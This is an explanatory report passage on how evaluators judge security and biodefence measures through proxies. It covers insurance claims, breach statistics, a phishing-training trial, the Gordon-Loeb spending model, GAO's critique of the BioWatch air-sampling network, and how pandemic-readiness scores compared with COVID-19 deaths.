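Companies pay for security to avoid losing money, data and working time, but researchers can seldom measure those losses well. They often count an earlier step in the attack instead, because it is more common or easier to observe. The table lists five outcomes, from the harm itself to the most remote proxy.

| Outcome | Example | Why an improvement may not reach the level above |
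|---|---|---|
| Losses | Money a firm loses to a ransomware attack | (This is the harm itself) |
| Breaches | Firms whose systems attackers entered | A few large breaches may cause most of the losses |
| Compromised accounts | Email accounts that attackers took over | One unprotected account may be enough for a breach |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a phone's software | Attackers never use most flaws, and can get in by other routes |
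| Behaviour in tests | Employees who click on a fake malicious email, or defenders' results in a staged attack | Real attackers may do something the test didn't include |

Herley argued that a year without a breach doesn't prove that a firm is secure. A large enough comparison can still show that one group of firms suffers less harm than another.

### Losses and insurance claims

According to *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, firms have usually considered data on their defences, incidents and losses too sensitive to share. Many may also not know how much they lost. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, analysed an Israeli government survey in which only about 10% of the firms that had dealt with an incident reported any harm, perhaps because the costs are hard to estimate. Governments rarely say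 what level of harm they are aiming for. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* observes that when they do, they tend to set absolute goals such as "defeat ransomware".

Insurers have better records, because a claim involves a real loss. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of security measures, 11 of them from industry. Installing security updates quickly and reducing the attack surface (the parts of a network that an attacker can reach) performed best. The insurer Coalition found that customers using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. The broker Marsh found that firms using "hardening techniques", such as switching off services they don't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make one.

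These figures describe insured firms, which may differ from uninsured ones. An insurer that turns away applicants with weak security learns little about them, and its claims data omit incidents it helped a customer resolve without a formal claim.

Firms that adopt one security measure also tend to adopt others, which could exaggerate the effect of almost any single measure on claims. For example, 69% of ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication (MFA) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. MFA requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, but doesn't restore locked files, so the firms that used it were probably better prepared in general.

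Commercial interest is a further reason for caution, because a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product doesn't work. BitSight, which sells security ratings, found that its own main rating was the best predictor of ransomware incidents. The industry studies also had no conventional peer review and often left out details of their methods.

The review describes it as reassuring that the two best measures are things an IT team can do without buying a particular product. That makes simple salesmanship a less likely explanation. But an outsider can scan for missing updates and exposed services over the internet, so researchers study these two problems more often than defences inside the network, some of which may work just as well.

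### Breaches are rare, and well-defended firms may report more of them

Suppose 5% of firms suffer a breach each year, and a new measure would halve this to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 900 firms with the measure and 900 without it. If the measure instead cuts the yearly probability of a breach from 0.5% to 0.25%, they need about 9,400 in each group.

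These numbers are illustrative, but the increase would occur generally, because how much researchers can learn depends mainly on the number of breaches. In both studies, roughly 45 unprotected firms and 23 protected ones would suffer a breach. The insurer At-Bay reported an average claims frequency of 0.12%, and detecting a halving of that rate would take about 39,000 firms in each group.

Researchers can rarely assign security measures at random to many firms, so they usually compare firms that chose their own. Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed attempts to quantify cyber risk and showed that simple comparisons can produce absurd results, such as associating more security spending, or installing updates, with *more* compromise. They recommend accounting for threat (roughly, how hard attackers try) and exposure (roughly, how much there is to attack). Studies that did this found that security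 mattered.

Firms with stronger defences can have more security incidents if they are attacked more often. If attackers try a bank 1,000 times and succeed 1% of the time, and try a bakery ten times and succeed 20% of the time, the bank has ten incidents and the bakery has two, even though each attack on the bank is one-twentieth as likely to succeed. The bank probably also has monitoring tools that detect intrusions the bakery would miss. Some firms buy their defences only after an attack, so the incident leads to the spending.

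Gandal and colleagues found this pattern in Israel, where firms with more precautions reported more incidents. To address this, they used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how many precautions a firm takes but should not otherwise affect incidents. They chose a set of government security instructions from 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew about the instructions, 384 said they had implemented them fully. Those 384 averaged 15.8 of the 20 precautions on the survey's list, and 42% had dealt with an incident in the past year. The other 609 averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49% had dealt with an incident.

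Dividing the seven-point gap in incidents by the gap of 1.1 precautions suggests that each precaution lowers the chance of an incident by about six percentage points. This is a simplified illustration, because the full model also adjusts for firms' size, industry and internet use. Gandal and colleagues estimate that adopting six basic precautions reduces the probability of an incident from 80% to 42% for the firms at highest risk.

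That effect is probably too large, because the method attributes the whole gap in incidents to about one extra precaution. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, but a vigilant firm may also configure its systems more carefully, which would prevent incidents without adding to its count of precautions. The survey also counted attempts that the firm's security team had dealt with, so an "incident" was not necessarily a breach.

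### From accounts to organisations

Studies of accounts can be far more precise than studies of firms because there are many more accounts. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication (MFA) reduced the risk of compromise by 99% among accounts on its own system. But when Marsh compared eleven security measures across whole organisations, MFA was associated with the smallest reduction in claims.

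Both results could be right. Suppose a firm has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of compromise in a year, and that MFA cuts this to 0.01%. The firm sets up MFA on 950 accounts and overlooks 50. If the risks are independent, the chance that attackers take over at least one account falls from nearly 100% to about 45%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 50 accounts without MFA.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* also suggests that MFA may have ranked low because Marsh's clients are large organisations with more capable attackers. In a study of Google accounts, using a device as the second proof of identity stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password), but only 76% of targeted attacks. The low ranking may also be a statistical accident, because Marsh's comparison didn't adjust for other differences between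 firms.

### Android and memory-safe languages

Counting vulnerabilities is a less direct way to measure harm. One study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures, drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random from a list. Of the 137 that could affect four imaginary firms, the scheme fully or partly dealt with 98.5%. The share of attacks it would stop could differ, because attackers don't choose flaws at random, and only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited.

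Google's Android operating system shows how much a change in programming can reduce vulnerabilities. *Memory-safety* flaws let a program read or write parts of a device's memory that it shouldn't, and attackers can use them to take control. The older languages C and C++ largely leave programmers to avoid these flaws themselves. Researchers have developed languages that prevent most of them automatically, and Google has adopted several, including Rust.

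The share of Android vulnerabilities that involved memory safety fell from 76% to 24% in the six years to 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it was below 20% in 2025. The company achieved this without rewriting all its old code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) recommends concentrating on new code, since older code has fewer flaws left as people find and fix them.

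One type of flaw can also make up a smaller share of the total because other flaws become more common. The number of memory-safety flaws did fall here, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. But if the 2024 number was close to 50, the percentages imply that other flaws rose from about 70 to nearly 160. If other flaws had stayed at 70, memory-safety flaws would still have made up about 42% of the total.

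Google was using other defences, including tools that search code for mistakes, sandboxes that isolate programs from one another, and a memory allocator called Scudo that makes some flaws impossible to exploit. So the fall since 2019 can't be credited entirely to new languages.

The comparison between languages is stronger evidence. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to search the Rust code, but even if they found five more, the rate would still be more than 800 times lower than for C and C++.

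Google caught the one flaw before any public release, and Scudo would have made it unexploitable anyway.

A large fall in vulnerabilities need not reduce attacks in proportion. If attackers need only a handful of good flaws a year, they may find enough among 50 almost as easily as among 223, or turn to phishing. Attacks could also fall by a larger proportion than vulnerabilities because, as Vander Stoep points out, attackers can chain memory-safety flaws together to get past other defences. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to count attacks on Android users.

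### A controlled trial of phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. They then check whether fewer people click the next time. These figures can mislead because only people who click are trained, so the trained group contains a higher share of people who were already easy to fool. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that the data mix this lasting vulnerability with real changes in behaviour.

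Click rates also depend on which phishing email is sent. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that 30.8% of recipients clicked on a message about vacation policy, but only 1.8% clicked on one about resetting an Outlook password. An employer who sent the first in January and the second in October would see the click rate fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything.

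Ho and colleagues avoided both problems with a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health. The trial included more than 19,500 employees and used ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. Each group had roughly 3,950 people, divided into subgroups that received the emails in different orders.

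On average, the failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. After adjusting for other differences, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The effect is statistically clear but small. An attacker may need only one employee to click, and if 12% of 10,000 employees would click on an email without training, a reduction of 1.7 points would still leave 1,030 who click.

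More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received interactive training without completing any. However, employees chose whether to finish, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

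The trial took place in a single organisation and measured clicks rather than stolen passwords or breaches, but its results fit earlier evidence. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more susceptible. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found some benefit but attributed it to the periodic reminder that phishing exists, since few employees read the material.

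Training might also help by getting people to report suspicious emails sooner, but Ho and colleagues didn't measure this. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could quickly reveal a new phishing campaign, so a funder might get more from a trial of faster reporting than from another trial of training pages.

### The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending

If an evaluator knows how much a measure reduces the chance of a breach, the simplest way to value it is an *expected-loss* calculation, which multiplies probability by cost. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $2 million. Its expected loss is $200,000. A measure that costs $30,000 and lowers the chance to 6% reduces the expected loss by $80,000, for a net benefit of $50,000.

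In 2002 Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this calculation into a model of how much a firm should spend. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, and *L* the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The expected loss is then *vL*. If spending *z* reduces the chance of success to *S*(*z*), the firm gains:

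net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of *S* in which each extra dollar helps less than the one before. In both, the best amount is at most 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. For the firm above, that limit is about $74,000.

The bound is easiest to derive for the family in which every dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion, so that *S*(*z*) = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*). Setting the derivative of the net benefit to zero gives:

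best spending = ln(*kvL*) / *k*

Dividing by *vL* gives ln(*x*) / *x*, where *x* = *kvL* is the number of dollars that the first dollar of spending saves. This fraction is largest when *x* = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*, or about 37%. If *x* is below 1, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves less than it costs. If *x* is 50, the firm should spend only about 8% of the expected loss, because the measure is so effective. The 37% is therefore a maximum, and a firm that treats it as a target will usually spend too much.

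Baryshnikov and Lelarge later showed independently that the ceiling holds whenever *S* is log-convex, as *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) explains. *S* is log-convex if each further dollar cuts the remaining probability by no greater a percentage than the last dollar did.

Counterexamples are easy to construct when this condition fails. Suppose a firm with an expected loss of $200,000 can buy a system for $150,000 that removes the whole risk but is useless until complete. The firm should buy it, even though that means spending 75% of the expected loss. The best level of spending can exceed the ceiling even when returns diminish smoothly. Suppose instead that spending a fraction *f* of the $200,000 leaves (1 − *f*)² of the risk. Each dollar helps less than the previous one, but the firm still does best by spending half, or $100,000.

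The original model also covers a single period with a fixed threat. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts. The firm in the model considers only its average loss, so a breach that would bankrupt it gets no extra weight.

The most serious practical difficulty is that *S* is hard to measure in the studies of breaches and claims. A firm can put a guess for *S* into the formula and get a precise budget, but the budget is no more reliable than the guess.

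*L* also normally includes only the firm's own losses. If a breach would cost the firm $2 million and its customers another $8 million, the total expected loss is $1 million a year, and including customers' losses raises the ceiling from about $74,000 to about $368,000. A firm that ignores those losses may spend far less than would be best for society.

### When attackers choose another victim

A firm's security can also harm others if it sends attackers elsewhere. Suppose a criminal group has time to attack ten firms a year and picks the easiest. If one of these firms improves its defences, the group may attack the next easiest firm instead. The first firm has averted an attack, but the group still attacks ten firms that year.

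This *displacement* can mislead even a randomized trial. Suppose 2,000 similar firms suffer 100 successful attacks a year. Researchers give a new defence to half of them, and the next year the protected firms suffer 20 attacks and the others 80. The total is still 100 because the attackers have only changed victims, yet comparing the two groups suggests that the defence cut attacks by 75%. The trial also can't show whether giving every firm the defence would reduce attacks sharply, because criminals would run out of easy targets, or hardly at all, because they would find a way around it.

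A better design would vary the share of firms that get the defence, for example by protecting most firms in some industries and few in others. Researchers could then compare total losses across industries, including losses at unprotected firms. They would need many industries, and attackers might still move from one to another.

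## Judging a detector that has never met an attack

BioWatch, a US network that samples city air for germs an attacker might release, has run since 2003 without an attack to detect. Cybersecurity researchers can at least count breaches, but BioWatch's evaluators have to judge from tests, models and alarms whether it would work.

The US government created BioWatch after someone posted anthrax spores in 2001, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. According to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had collectors in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the President announcing the programme, because it adapted equipment already used for other air monitoring. By 2015 there were about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas, and the budget for that fiscal year was nearly $87 million.

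Each collector draws air through a filter. Once a day someone takes the filter to a public health laboratory, where technicians copy selected stretches of DNA until there is enough to identify. They run one test for each of five agents, including anthrax. If a test is positive, they look for other stretches of the same agent's DNA. If they find those too, the laboratory declares an alarm, which DHS calls a BioWatch Actionable Result. Sampling takes up to 24 hours, transport up to four and laboratory work up to eight, so an alarm comes 12 to 36 hours after the collector catches the agent.

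The system has changed little since. *BioWatch* (2026), a DHS fact sheet from May, still describes daily filter collection, now in more than 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states. Mauroni's *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 New York Times article saying that detection systems such as BioWatch "have never been significantly updated".

### Six steps, and the one DHS left out

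Nobody can release anthrax over a city to see whether the alarm goes off. An evaluator can instead work through six steps:

1. Define the attack that the system should detect.
2. Set performance requirements, such as the lowest concentration that a detector must find, and how reliably.
3. Test the components.
4. Test the whole detector with harmless substitutes.
5. Use the results to model releases over a city and estimate the network's *probability of detection*, the chance that it signals when an agent is present.
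6. Ask whether a response would come in time to save lives.

DHS told GAO that BioWatch should detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, meaning people who fall ill, whether or not they die. But in 12 years DHS had not derived any performance requirements from this aim.

Without a requirement, nobody can tell whether a test result is good enough. Suppose a detector reliably finds an agent at 100 particles per litre of air. That is sensitive enough if an attack with 10,000 casualties would produce 500 particles per litre at the nearest collector, but not if it would produce only 20.

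GAO recommended that DHS set requirements before paying for upgrades. DHS agreed, but said its existing tests already provided a baseline for future equipment. As GAO pointed out, that doesn't solve the problem, because a baseline can show that a new detector is better than the old one, but not that either could detect an attack.

### Testing with harmless substitutes

DHS commissioned four main tests of the current system:

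| Test | What it measured | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Lowest concentration that the whole detector can find | Killed agents; no dust, smoke or exhaust |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Losses when washing the filter and extracting DNA | Killed agents; only part of the system |
| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | Share of particles the collector traps and releases into liquid | Substitute for only one agent, anthrax |
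| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | Whether the DNA tests find the agents and ignore other organisms | No airborne particles |

The results of component tests are hard to combine because material can also be lost between stages. For example, if three stages of a hypothetical detector each keep 80% of a sample, about 51% should survive, but if another 20% is lost at each of the two handovers, only about 33% does. An evaluator therefore also needs the fourth step, a test of the whole detector.

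Even the whole-detector test at Dugway took place in a chamber and used killed agents, which may not behave like live ones. DHS also arranged an outdoor trial, and the system detected a substitute for one agent. But the testers didn't systematically vary the concentration and measure it independently, so the trial couldn't show the lowest concentration the system can detect. The substitute also required a different DNA test from the one BioWatch uses for the real agent.

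A National Research Council committee had proposed a better design in 2004. Testers would use killed strains of closely related organisms, which they can release outdoors, and change one condition at a time. They might compare a killed relative with the live agent in a laboratory, then compare the killed relative indoors and outdoors. Together the two comparisons give some idea of how the detector would respond to a live agent outdoors, which nobody has tested. DHS said it had based its approach on this framework. But GAO found that the Dugway sensitivity test used no related strains, which means some of the uncertainty was avoidable.

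DHS also checks its laboratories by sending them filters spiked with killed agents, much as researchers plant faults in AI models to see whether a method finds them. These checks use a single concentration, so they can show that a laboratory has become worse at detecting the agents, but not the smallest amount it can detect.

### From one detector to a whole city

Even a perfect detector will miss an attack if the wind carries the agent past it. When St. Charles County, in Missouri, joined BioWatch, an official explained that the air there moves from west to east. A release from the west would already have crossed the county by the time the existing collectors near St. Louis detected it.

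Evaluators need models to estimate how often a network would miss an attack. DHS told GAO that modelling supported its claim that the network could detect attacks causing 10,000 casualties, but none of the studies it supplied tested that claim. Sandia National Laboratories had modelled hypothetical networks, assuming a range of sensitivities and the best possible placement of collectors. Other studies, which DHS used to choose sites for real collectors, included a test result for only one agent, from a 2004 test of an older version of the system. No analysis combined results from the four main tests with a model of the network as deployed.

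The models also used a single estimate of the dose of each agent needed to infect people. For anthrax, that estimate comes from experiments on other primates. If anthrax is more infectious than estimated, a smaller release would be enough to cause 10,000 casualties. BioWatch would be less likely to detect that smaller release, so the models would overstate the system's ability to meet its aim.

DHS replied that it had already put its test results into models. GAO noted that the programme's own officials had said otherwise.

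### Attacks detected or people protected

GAO and DHS also disagreed about what to measure. GAO wanted the probability of detecting attacks with more than 10,000 casualties. DHS preferred the *fraction of population protected*, which is roughly the probability of detection with more weight on attacks that infect more people.

The two measures can differ greatly. In a hypothetical set of ten simulated attacks, one infects 500,000 people, the other nine infect 12,000 each, and everyone infected falls ill. The network detects the largest attack and three of the others, so its probability of detection is 40%. But the detected attacks account for 536,000 of the 608,000 people infected, so the fraction of population protected is 88%.

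DHS argued that a public health programme should care most about the attacks that infect the most people. That is reasonable, and its measure may even be the better one for estimating lives saved. But the measure can't show whether BioWatch meets its stated aim, because a network scoring 88% could miss most of the attacks it is supposed to detect. The score also depends heavily on which attacks the modellers include. If an attacker can only manage a release that infects 12,000 people, the 88% is irrelevant and the network will probably miss the release. When GAO asked what a given score implied about the attacks BioWatch could detect, officials declined to explain.

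### 149 alarms and no attacks

BioWatch laboratories declared 149 alarms from 2003 through 2014, or about 12 a year. None came from an attack or a threat to public health. The number varied widely from year to year for reasons nobody has explained, then fell after 2010. The laboratories declared no alarms between the last change to the DNA tests, in December 2012, and the end of 2014.

DHS objected to calling these results false positives because the target DNA was really there. The National Academies committee that reviewed BioWatch in 2011 called them operational false positives because no attack had taken place. The committee's term is more useful to a city official deciding whether to close an airport. A *false alarm* is a signal that leads people to consider acting when no attack has occurred, and all 149 fit that definition. DHS's defence is also weak by its own standard, because most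 of the alarms, according to GAO, came from tests for the bacterium that causes tularaemia. The tests had picked up a harmless relative that lives naturally in the environment and that scientists had no reason to look for before BioWatch began.

Several changes probably reduced the alarms. In 2008, DHS stopped testing for *Brucella*, the only other agent to have caused any. In 2011 it adopted a stricter threshold for a positive result, and by the end of 2012 it had introduced DNA tests that distinguish the tularaemia bacterium from its relatives. A stricter threshold generally makes a test less sensitive, so the 2011 change may also have made the system more likely to miss an attack. The National Academies warned that there is no permanent solution, because bacteria keep evolving.

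How seriously an official should take an alarm depends mostly on how often attacks occur. For illustration, suppose BioWatch raises 12 false alarms a year and detects 80% of attacks, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. It would then detect an average of 0.0008 attacks a year, compared with 12 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15,000 would be an attack.

The two years without alarms improve these odds, but by an uncertain amount. A system that averages 1.5 false alarms a year would still have about a 5% chance of going two years without one. At that false alarm rate, with the same chances of attack and detection, about one alarm in 1,900 would be real.

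An anthrax alarm would be much stronger evidence of an attack than another tularaemia alarm, because none of the 149 alarms was for anthrax.

### Whether the response would come in time

If nearly all alarms are false, officials have good reason to check before they act. Closing an airport is expensive, and giving antibiotics to people who don't need them wastes the stockpile and causes side effects. Public health officials also told Sandia they would lose credibility if they took such steps needlessly. But checking uses up the time BioWatch is supposed to save.

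After an alarm, local officials hold a call, and a national call follows an hour or two later. Officials may order more laboratory work. They then have to establish who was exposed, decide where to hand out medicine, and get it there. GAO found that the time these steps take could vary from place to place, and that nobody could say how many lives an earlier warning would save.

In a model of anthrax attacks, the speed of detection matters less than the speed of distributing medicine. More people die if officials detect the attack after two days and need ten more to distribute medicine than if they detect it after five days and need two more. A city that pays for faster detection by cutting its distribution staff could therefore end up with more deaths.

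Without BioWatch, doctors would eventually notice the attack when patients fell ill, so the averted burden includes only the people whom the earlier warning saves. Many of Sandia's estimates of lives saved assume that BioWatch has detected the attack. If an early warning would save 5,000 people but the network detects only 40% of such attacks, it saves 2,000 people per attack on average (these numbers are again illustrative).

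### How many lives would cover the cost

An evaluator who can't estimate a detector's benefit can still calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000 and BioWatch detected 80% of attacks, it would detect one every 1,250 years on average. At $87 million a year, the system would cost about $109 billion per attack detected. If a life is worth $10 million, it would break even only if each detection saved about 10,900 lives.

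The result depends heavily on the chance of an attack, as this illustrative table shows:

| Yearly chance of an attack | Share of alarms that are attacks, at 12 false alarms a year | Lives each detected attack must save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 150 | 109 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,500 | 1,090 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 10,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 109,000 |

If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, BioWatch can't break even on one with exactly 10,000 casualties, even if everyone who fell ill would otherwise have died. It could break even on a much larger attack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which wants to replace BioWatch, imagined anthrax attacks on 11 cities hosting matches in the 2026 World Cup. According to HSToday, the detectors fail in this scenario and 46,257 people die. To break even at the same 1 in 1,000 chance, a working system would need to save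 nearly a quarter of them.

The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as less illness and a smaller clean-up, and some costs, such as the time local officials spend on false alarms. These omissions probably matter less than the error in the estimated chance of an attack, which could be a factor of ten or more. Going 23 years without a large attack makes an annual chance much above 12% unlikely, because even at 12% there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. But 23 years without one would be unsurprising whether the annual chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The National Academies criticised how DHS estimated the probability of an attack in its own assessments of bioterrorism risk.

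### Activity counts, deterrence and the one true detection

DHS reports under the heading "Successes and Impacts" that BioWatch protects about a third of the US population, supports more than 80 special events a year, and delivers more than 1,100 training sessions and 100 exercises and drills. DHS's fact sheet from the previous September, *BioWatch* (2025), gives the same figures. These are proxy measures of adoption, and they would be just as high if the detectors missed every attack. "Protects" here means only that people live in an area with collectors.

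A defender could say that BioWatch works by deterring attackers. GAO did not assess this, because it considered deterrence difficult or impossible to discuss meaningfully in its report. But an evaluator can calculate how much deterrence alone would justify the program's $87 million cost. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $100 billion at $10 million per life. BioWatch would then have to lower the yearly chance of an attack by about 0.09 percentage points. That means deterring about 9% of attacks if the chance would otherwise be 1 in 100, which is at least conceivable, but 87% if it would be 1 in 1,000. An attacker might also switch to an agent or a city that BioWatch doesn't monitor, which would reduce the benefit.

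Another defence is that a single true detection would justify the cost. Mauroni thinks similar reasoning has kept BioWatch running, because nobody wanted to be blamed for closing a system that might have identified an attack. One detection could easily have justified the spending so far. At $87 million a year, 23 years of BioWatch cost about $2 billion, and a detection that saved 200 lives would have repaid all of it. But a funder deciding whether to pay for next year can't assume an attack will happen, and has to multiply the benefit by the chance of one. Otherwise, the same argument would justify a detector for every imaginable threat.

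### The replacements

DHS began developing an automatic detector in 2003, the year BioWatch started. This third-generation detector, Gen-3, would have collected and analysed air every four to six hours and sent the result to officials electronically. DHS tested equipment from two companies in 2010 and 2011. One company dropped out after failing to meet a requirement. Equipment also malfunctioned in field tests, which testers attributed to traffic fumes and metallic dust from train brakes.

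DHS cancelled Gen-3 in April 2014, after concluding that its advantages didn't justify the cost of switching. The New York Times article that Mauroni quotes blames a lack of funding for the failure to modernise such detectors. Funding may have contributed, but GAO's account of Gen-3 also includes unreliable equipment and doubtful benefits.

The claimed savings relied on a flattering counterfactual. The existing system cost about $85 million a year with one round of tests a day, and an automatic one would have cost $96 million a year, not counting its purchase. DHS found a saving only by comparing the automatic system with a version of BioWatch that ran three rounds a day, at $205 million a year. When GAO asked for evidence of the other benefits, officials called them "common sense".

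Running more tests could also produce more false alarms. If each round of tests were as likely to produce a false alarm as in BioWatch's first 12 years, running six to eight rounds a day would increase false alarms from 12 a year to between 72 and 96.

The next attempt was Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21. GAO's *Biodefense* examined it in 2021, when DHS had not yet chosen the technology. Sensors would monitor the air continuously, and an algorithm would pick out unusual readings. DHS hoped the algorithm would filter out pollen, soil and diesel exhaust, which can give signals similar to those of a dangerous agent. But nobody had used such an algorithm to detect biological agents in a city. GAO recommended that DHS get independent assessments of whether each critical technology was ready, including how the whole system worked with the algorithm, before committing itself.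 Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department later paused BD21 pending a study of its capabilities.

DHS is preparing to spend again. FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) quotes an official who says that about 16 detection technologies are usually being tested in the New York subway. The department is also running a competition worth nearly $1 million for algorithms that find known and unknown threats in the mixed genetic material of an environmental sample. It had chosen eight finalists by November, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists in $1 Million "Ready, Set… ID the Biothreat" Challenge* (2026).

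The competition ends with a blinded validation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026). If the organisers keep secret which samples contain a threat, they can measure missed threats and false alarms on the same data before DHS buys anything. But the "unknown" threats will be ones the organisers thought of, and an algorithm can't find an agent that the collector failed to catch. DHS will still need to decide how small an attack the winner must detect to be good enough.

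## Checking readiness scores and exercises against real emergencies

No attack has ever tested BioWatch, but in 2020 COVID-19 tested governments' wider preparations for epidemics. Until then, evaluators had judged those preparations mainly with *readiness metrics*, which are scores, assigned before an event, for the capacity to prevent or respond to it. They had also used *exercises*, which are staged events in which they observe how people or systems perform. The pandemic let researchers compare both with a real emergency.

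### How a readiness score is built

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index gives 195 countries a score from 0 to 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, produces it with the research company Economist Impact and Brown University. They build the score in four steps:

1. Choose the indicators. The 2021 edition has 37, in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions such as how effective the government is.
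2. Collect evidence on each indicator from publicly available sources.
3. Convert the evidence into points.
4. Weight the points and average them.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change the ranking. Suppose country A scores 90 for its plans and 40 for its hospitals, while country B scores 50 and 70. If plans and hospitals count equally, A leads by 65 to 60. If hospitals count twice as much, B leads by 63 to 57. Averaging also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which may not happen in an epidemic, where excellent laboratories do little good if nobody acts on their results.

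WHO launched its Joint External Evaluation (JEE) after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16. A government that volunteers for an evaluation first assesses itself. Outside experts then visit to review the evidence with government officials, and together they agree on a score from 1 to 5 for each indicator. According to *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries, WHO meant the scores as benchmarks for national planning, not for comparing countries.

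The two measures mostly agree. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

### COVID-19 as a test of the scores

The 2019 edition of the index, published shortly before the pandemic, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. If the scores measured protection, countries near the top should have lost fewer people. Early studies found either no such pattern or the reverse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020, and found that countries with higher scores tended to report somewhat more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE.

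The relationship between readiness scores and death rates also depended on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined major European Union countries and the UK. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. By then, countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, as the index's makers would have hoped.

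Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the reversed result to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics in highly rated countries. None of these is a failure of preparedness. A country that records its deaths properly is better prepared than one that doesn't, but comparing reported deaths makes it look worse.

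Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for age and under-reporting in 183 countries. Instead of reported deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. They then calculated how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at US rates for each age

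These two invented countries show how much difference the correction can make. In both, the reference death rate is 1% for people over 65 and 0.05% for everyone else.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Deaths recorded as COVID-19 | 16,200 | 2,640 |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 13,200 |
| Deaths expected at reference rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
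| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The older country recorded six times as many COVID-19 deaths, but for its age structure it did twice as well.

Ledesma and colleagues found that the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before they adjusted for age and −0.39 after. When they also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, against a worldwide average of 1.79. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows a similar shift. At 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After a correction for incomplete data, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after a further correction for age, 10% fewer. Only the last estimate comes close to statistical significance.

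### What remains in dispute

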